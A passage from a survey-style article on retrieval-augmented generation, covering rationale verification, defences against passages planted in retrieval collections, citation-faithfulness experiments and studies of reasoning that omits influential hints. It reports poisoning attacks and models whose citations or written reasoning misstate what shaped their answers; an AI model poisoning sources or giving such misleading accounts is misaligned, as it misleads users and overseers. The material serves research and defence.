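| Average passage score | 25.9 | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| SURE-RAG | 16.4 | 36.0 | 54.6 |
| Perfect ranking (estimate) | 0 | 35 | 53 |

The last row follows from the others. At 70% coverage, about 47% of the answers had enough support, which is a third of all the examples. If only a third of the examples had enough evidence, any answers beyond that third would be unsupported, even from a perfect system. The meaningful comparison is therefore at 30% coverage. Out of 1,000 questions, SURE-RAG would answer 300, and 49 of those answers would lack support, compared with 78 using the average passage score. Answering 200 more questions would add about 131 unsupported answers.

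Many of these unsupported answers are true. To create cases with insufficient evidence, Qiu and colleagues kept the correct answer and changed only the passages, so the risk measures faithfulness to the passages rather than accuracy. On its own benchmark, the verifier beat GPT-4o at assigning the three labels, with an F1 of 89.5 against 72.8. But it did much worse than GPT-4o on HaluBench, a collection of more natural hallucinations, where its F1 for finding unsafe answers was 33.4 against 73.9. A company would have to set the threshold using its own questions. SURE-RAG, too, would probably label 80 mg as supported if the false leaflet were its only evidence.

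### Searching for a refutation

A retriever looks for text similar to the question, so a question with a false premise tends to bring back text that shares the premise. To counter this, *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) drafts an answer from the retrieved passages, then writes new queries to find text that would refute the draft. A small classifier estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the model rewrites the answer using both sets of passages. In one example, the draft recommended defibrillation for a patient whose heart had flatlined. The search found medical guidance against it, and the system corrected the answer.

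Ravishankara tested this with GPT-4o on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, using two fixed collections of web search results, the second with more counter-evidence. The baselines were prompted versions of Self-RAG, in which the model grades its own evidence and answer, and CRAG, which can search again when the passages look poor.

| Result (%) | First collection | With more counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
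| Accuracy, Self-RAG | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Accuracy, CRAG | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| Accuracy, FVA-RAG | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Drafts that FVA-RAG overturned | 24.5 | 29.3 |

On the second collection, FVA-RAG was right on 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong and wrong on 60 that Self-RAG got right. The gain is well beyond what chance would explain, but TruthfulQA suits the method because the web contains many refutations of popular myths. Ravishankara did not include plain RAG in the comparison, so the improvement over it is unknown.

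In the pharmacist's case, a search for evidence against 80 mg might find the manufacturer's leaflet. But the classifier detects only that two texts disagree. It would give the same result if the draft gave the correct 20 mg and the search found the faulty copy, so the model would still have to decide which text is correct. The refuting passages also come from the same collection as the first ones, so if every document there gives 80 mg, the draft passes.

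### Deliberately planted passages

Someone who can add documents to a collection, or edit web pages that feed into it, can plant passages that lead a model to a chosen wrong answer. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences against such passages, including InstructRAG, which writes a rationale but does not verify it. With Llama-3.1-8B and one planted passage per question, plain RAG gave the planted answer to 73% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and InstructRAG to 37%. When every retrieved passage was planted, InstructRAG's rate rose to 69%.

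With GPT-4o, writing a rationale did not help on any of the three question sets. On HotpotQA, the share of planted answers rose from 48% to 63%. No experiment explains these results, but a capable model may also be good at justifying why a false passage answers the question.

A closer relative of Factual Evidence did much better by comparing sources. In the system that Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, describe, one model turns the passages into short claims and an auditor compares claims from different documents. A further check decides whether the approved claims can answer the question, and a last model answers from those claims alone. For a claim c, the auditor calculates

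R(c) = I(c) · (1 − S(c))

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same thing from other documents that agree with it. It rejects a claim when R exceeds 0.65. Over five question sets, planted answers fell from 27.5% with plain RAG to 2.1%.

Most of this protection comes from the auditor's comparison of documents. Without the auditor, the rate of planted answers averaged about 41%, against 6% for the full system in the same test. So turning passages into claims and hiding the original text from the answerer, as Factual Evidence also does, gave little protection without that comparison. Asking a model to look for contradictions in its reasoning was also much less effective. On two of the question sets, it lowered the rate only from 34% to 24%, and in some cases the model noticed a contradiction and still gave the planted answer.

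The system also declined to answer 40% of questions when nothing was planted. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly and about 11% incorrectly, compared with 53% and 47% for plain RAG. The formula may explain some of the refusals. If only one document contains the Tarvexin kidney limit, S is 0, and I is high because the limit determines the answer, so the auditor could reject a true and essential fact. Planted documents that support one another have a higher S, and in a test with such documents, 70.3% got past the auditor.

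Results like these also depend on how researchers count a planted answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested an adapted version of TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. TrustRAG groups similar passages to find suspicious ones and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge. The planted answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without this defence, because with the defence it disappeared from 20 responses and appeared in 20 others. The researchers read the changed responses and found that 14 of the 20 that gained the planted answer mentioned it without endorsing it. An LLM judge counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it.

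By the same measure, a prompt that only told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61. A detector based on retrieval scores stopped 59 of 60 responses containing the planted answer when one passage was planted, but none when all five passages were planted.

Information about the source can help where the text itself gives no clue. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, split documents into short facts, score each for relevance and credibility, and build a chain of reasoning from the best. They added one false document per question and compared known credibility with a language model's guesses:

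| Exact match (%), Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Plain RAG, one false document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| ReliableRAG, known credibility | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| ReliableRAG, guessed credibility | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |

Guessing still helped, but it scored 10 to 16 points lower than knowing. The guesses also rely on what the model learned in training, which is useful for Wikipedia facts but much less useful for a company's private documents.

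### Context checks, independent sources and trusted collections

A context check compares the rationale with the retrieved text. An independent source, such as the regulator's own register of dose limits, is evidence whose errors have a different origin from those in the retrieved text. Two websites that copied the same faulty leaflet are not independent of each other. *GPE* (2026), a test of fact-checking with planted evidence, therefore maps where documents reuse one another's material. In a trusted collection, only certain people can add documents, and someone is responsible for keeping them current.

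| Problem | Context check | Independent source | Trusted collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a true passage | Can catch it | Can catch it | Does not help |
| A necessary passage is missing | Can notice if it tests for sufficiency | Can supply the fact | Helps only if it holds the passage |
| One passage is false and others are true | Can reveal a conflict if it compares passages | Can show which is right | Makes this less likely |
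| Every passage repeats the same false claim | Approves the claim | Can catch it | Makes this less likely |
| The official document is out of date | Approves the old figure | Can catch it if more recent | Helps only if someone updates it |

Restricting retrieval to a trusted, curated collection leaves some questions unanswered, whereas the open web covers almost everything but with uneven quality (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026). Ranking documents by source is a compromise. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance score by a weight for its type of source. In a test with 120 health documents, this reduced the retrieval of unreliable ones, but the test assumed that the type of source identifies which documents are unreliable. Such a ranking could put the manufacturer's leaflet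 above the faulty copy, but it would still favour the leaflet after the regulator had changed the limit.

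## What a rationale shows about the answer, and what it hides

Suppose the pharmacist gets the right answer, 20 mg, with a rationale that reports the Tarvexin leaflet correctly. She can confirm that the leaflet supports the dose, but not that the model took the dose from the leaflet. This matters when the leaflet changes, because a model that answered from memory may give the same dose even after the collection includes a new limit.

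Muneeswaran and colleagues claimed that the rationale in Factual Evidence shows how the model reached its answer, but they did not test this.

### A real input, but perhaps not the reason

The claim has some support. The answerer does not see the passages, so retrieved text can reach the answer only through the rationale. If the answer contains a fact from a private document that the model never saw in training, the rationale almost certainly supplied it, which an explanation written after the answer could not have done.

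But the answerer can also use its memory, and GPT-3.5 got more than half the questions in both test sets right without any retrieved text. Some of its correct PubMedQA answers were probably lucky guesses, since the only options are yes, no and maybe. Even so, the model might have answered many of these questions the same way whatever the rationale contained.

The model may also favour one answer from the start of the rationale and choose statements that fit it, since the question and passages are already in its prompt. InstructRAG's sample rationales come from a model that already had the answer, and they still read like ordinary reasoning. If a model chooses its statements to fit an answer, the final answer could depend entirely on the rationale even though the rationale is misleading about how the model reached it.

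### Changing a statement to see whether the answer follows

We can test whether the answer depends on the rationale by changing the limit in the corrected Tarvexin rationale from 20 mg to 25 mg and running the last call again. If the model now answers 25 mg, it used the rationale. If it still answers 20 mg, it got the figure from somewhere else, most likely its training.

Checking whether the rationale depends on the passages requires a separate test, in which the experimenter changes the figure in the leaflet and asks for a new rationale. The first draft is the best one to examine, because the verifier and refiner might replace a remembered 20 mg with the altered figure and hide the model's reliance on memory.

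Deleting a statement is simpler than altering it, but the result is harder to interpret. In the eflornithine example, the final answer cites two statements that make the same point, that blocking an enzyme affects hair growth. Deleting either one would probably leave the answer unchanged, even if the model had used both. An altered figure is more informative because a model that repeats an invented number cannot have learned it in training. The altered figure has to be plausible, though, because a model might reject a limit of 2,000 mg and still rely on the rationale for ordinary doses.

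Muneeswaran and colleagues ran neither test, although the last call is short and repeating it would take little compute. The closest evidence comes from experiments on citations and on chain-of-thought reasoning.

### Four words that move a citation

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant facts in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on another source. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

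They tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved documents. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and asked the question again. When that document was relevant but previously uncited, the model cited it 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for documents it had already cited for something else and 12% for random ones.

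The paper's claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful is based on the first result, but it is stronger than the test supports. The model repeated the original phrase in only 63–70% of the new answers. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the planted document alongside the original one instead of in its place.

Khan and Bhuyan ran a stricter version with Qwen2.5-7B, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, then checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage.

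When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still in its prompt.

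Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, because a model might cite a passage even without the planted words. They measured the effect as

P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main test, the second term is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original prompt and the model, which always chooses the most probable next token, repeats its original answer. Another version replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. Without planted words, the model cited the replacement passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

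The control matters most for passages that the researchers chose because the model had already cited them for another sentence. After planting, the model cited 79–90% of these somewhere in its answer, which is not strong evidence of unfaithful citation because it had cited all of them without planting. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from a similar selection with no such control, so part of it may also come from passages that the model would have cited anyway.

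The table shows the main results for Qwen2.5-7B and for three search agents trained from it with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct answers:

| Citations that moved to the planted passage (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
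| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan estimate that one citation in seven is unfaithful. This fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but on QAMPARI the rate for Qwen2.5-7B is closer to one in eleven. These three sets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text. It is unclear why RAGTruth's rates are so much lower.

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference was for R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate rose by 3 points. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, though they normally run their own searches.

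A moved citation shows that wording influences which passage the model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right passage both times and then picked a citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing a passage that now contains the words could count as following instructions, though "Heath Ledger plays the" is weak support for a claim about the Joker.

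In Factual Evidence, a careful verifier would probably catch a citation to the television episode, because that passage does not support the statement. If two passages supported it, the verifier would approve a citation to either one, regardless of which the model had used.

### Replacing the fact itself

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the first condition. They took a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. The researchers set aside answers that gave neither value.

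On ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions, the share of such claims that came from memory rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% with 14 billion. It was highest for Llama-3.1-8B, at 15.7%. An early version of the test left the original value in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

The rates also depend on how false the new date is:

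| Claims from memory (%) | Date moved 2–5 years | Date moved 18–40 years | Date moved 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.5 | 13.3 | 17.6 |

The models apparently relied on memory more often when the passage looked wrong. The test therefore measures which source the models follow when memory and the passage conflict. When they agree, both may contribute to the answer, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

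Models cited claims from memory almost as often as their other claims. Among the four models that cited consistently, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation. In the experiment, a reader could have spotted the mismatch because the cited passage gave a different value. In normal use, the passage would usually agree with the claim, so the citation would look correct even though the claim came from memory.

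Abbas and colleagues then tested entailment models, which judge whether a text supports a claim, and found them no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory. They argue that any check of support will miss such claims, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about normal use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered values. A checker that compared dates properly should have rejected those claims, so the entailment models evidently failed at that comparison. A better verifier could catch the mismatch in an altered passage, but it still couldn't identify a claim from memory when the original passage supports it.

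Comparing probabilities worked better. The researchers measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed value, much as CTRL-RAG does for a whole response, and got an average AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. They still consider the method too inaccurate for flagging claims, because it detects what information the model had rather than what it used.

People also find it hard to judge where an answer came from. Three annotators read 120 questions with the altered passages and the answers, and any two of them agreed in only 75–81% of cases. Some answers were ambiguous because they included both values. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the passage's value and the one it had learned in training, with a warning that the passage seemed wrong. For a pharmacist, such a warning could be more useful than an answer that gives one value without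 mentioning the conflict.

Removing a fact from the context gives similar evidence for many more models. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models the same questions with and without the key fact, and told them to answer only from the context. Every model sometimes answered correctly without the fact, and within most families the larger models did so more often. The models may have guessed a few of these answers from the remaining text.

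Reasoning at length did not reliably stop models from answering without evidence. Switching on thinking raised the share of questions Qwen3-32B answered without the key fact from 34% to 56%, but lowered it from 32% to 17% for Qwen3.5-9B. These figures include wrong answers as well as remembered ones. They suggest that telling Factual Evidence's answerer to use only the rationale would not reliably stop it from answering from memory.

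### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Chain-of-thought experiments test whether the reasoning a model writes mentions what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that option. In another, the prompt claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted option, a judge checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

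Across 10,276 such switches, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 54% of those from the professor and 36% of those about their own earlier choice. Some switches may have happened by chance, leaving no influence to acknowledge. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so we can't tell how many happened by chance.

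The rates also depend on the judging method. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% when judged by Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.6% when judged by a combination of keyword rules and three other models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this study but 39% in an earlier one. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the gap.

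For a rationale-first pipeline, the most relevant result compares a model's thinking with its final reply. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword matching is crude, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question has little room to mention a hint. But a reasoning model would also think before writing a rationale, and the reader would see only the rationale, which could omit something that influenced the thinking, such as a suggestion in the user's question.

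### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether answers depend on the written steps. They removed one sentence from a model's reasoning, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and recorded whether the answer changed. They call the share of deletions that changed it "necessity". They also showed each sentence alone with the question, and call the share of sentences that were enough to recover the answer "sufficiency". The table covers 6 of their 16 models:

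| Model | Necessity, film reviews (%) | Sufficiency, film reviews (%) | Necessity, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 98.9 | 10.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 |

On medical exam questions, deleting a sentence from Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning changed its answer only 1.7% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it neither improves accuracy nor contains necessary steps. They call Kimi-K2.5's reasoning on mathematics "scaffolding" because asking for it raised accuracy by 94 points, even though hardly any single sentence was necessary.

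Calling a sentence "decorative" because it has low necessity overstates the evidence. After the sentence is deleted, the prompt still contains the question, so the model can work out the answer again. The remaining sentences may also repeat the deleted point or state the conclusion. The model may therefore have used the sentence the first time, even though it can answer without it.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy cannot explain scores as low as GPT-5.4's. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But their formula allows at most 1,000 routes, and two complete routes are enough to make any one deletion harmless.

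The highest scores look doubtful too. Film reviews have only two possible verdicts, positive and negative, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time. Yet o4-mini matched it in only 1.6% of cases in the sufficiency test, even though the prompt included the review itself. The software probably often failed to find a readable answer in o4-mini's output. If this also happened in the deletion test, missing answers would have counted as changed ones and inflated necessity. Fixing a fault in how the researchers' software read answers about news topics lowered Claude's necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

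These problems weaken the paper's main conclusion, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on what they write. GPT-OSS-120B is another counterexample. Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning, but its necessity was close to zero on film reviews and 11% on mathematics.

The same model had the second-highest acknowledgement rate in Young's study, at 84.9%. The two results are compatible, because a model can mention a hint that influenced its answer and still not need any particular sentence of its reasoning. But they show that a good score on one test of process-faithfulness is weak evidence of a good score on another.

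Deleting a sentence of the written reasoning changed Claude's answer 3% of the time for invented reviews with a single clear cue, and 35% of the time when the reviews mixed praise and criticism. Written reasoning may therefore matter more when the evidence conflicts than when the answer is obvious. Neither study used retrieved passages. Factual Evidence's last call would allow a cleaner deletion test, since the answerer cannot go back to the source text.

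### How explanations affect readers

A rationale could still help people catch wrong answers, even if it does not show how the model reached its answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers. Each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group got no help, one got ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, and one got a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from passages retrieved the same way. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

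| Readers' accuracy (%) | No help | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59 | 73 | 74 |
| Claims where the explanation was right | 61 | 79 | 87 |
| Claims where the explanation was wrong | 49 | 54 | 35 |

Readers took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. A rationale that cites or quotes its sources could mislead readers in the same way.

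Whether explanations help overall depends on how often they are right. If p is the share that are right, readers do better with explanations than with passages when

87p + 35(1 − p) > 79p + 54(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 70%. A pipeline that is right 97% of the time would be well above that threshold, assuming that readers behaved as they did in this experiment. They would still accept about two-thirds of the wrong explanations, compared with errors on just under half of the same claims when they read passages. In drug safety, those few accepted errors could matter more than the average. With only 16 people in each group, these estimates are rough.

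Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One group read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and another read the passages together with an explanation that cited them. Both remedies reduced people's trust in wrong explanations, but neither made readers more accurate than reading the passages alone. A pharmacist would see something close to the second remedy if Factual Evidence displayed its rationale beside the leaflet.

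*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including incorrect ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which adding passages to an explanation also reduced misplaced trust.

People also relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. If a refiner or consistency check removes a contradiction without correcting the underlying error, it therefore removes a sign that might have made the reader suspicious.

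Sources help only readers who look at them, and Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified Misguidance* that users rarely verify the pages an answer cites. They scored 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web on whether the source suited the question and whether the answer reported it accurately. Models that reported their sources more faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones, so a reader who opens a cited page and finds the claim there may still be reading the wrong kind of source.

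### Using a rationale to find evidence and errors

A rationale helps readers find evidence regardless of how the model reached its answer. The pharmacist can follow an identifier to the second passage of the leaflet and read the 20 mg limit herself. The benefit comes from reading the passage, which would be easier if the display put the original sentence beside each statement instead of listing references at the end.

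A rationale also helps engineers trace errors. If the system stores the passages, the draft rationale, the verifier's labels, the corrected rationale and the answer, an engineer can compare each stage with the one before to see whether a wrong dose came from a false passage, a misreading, a bad correction or the final model call. The same comparison can find unsupported steps behind right answers, like those in *GRACE*.

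The same record cannot show that a cited passage produced the answer, or that the rationale lists everything that influenced the model. A convincing rationale also does not make the answer more likely to be true, since readers in Si and colleagues' experiment found wrong explanations convincing too.

A company that needs its answers to follow its documents would have to test that directly. It could change a sample of facts to nearby false values in a copy of the collection, then check whether the draft rationales and final answers change with them. If the model still answers 20 mg after the copied leaflet is changed to 15 mg, it may also keep giving the old dose when the regulator actually lowers the limit.
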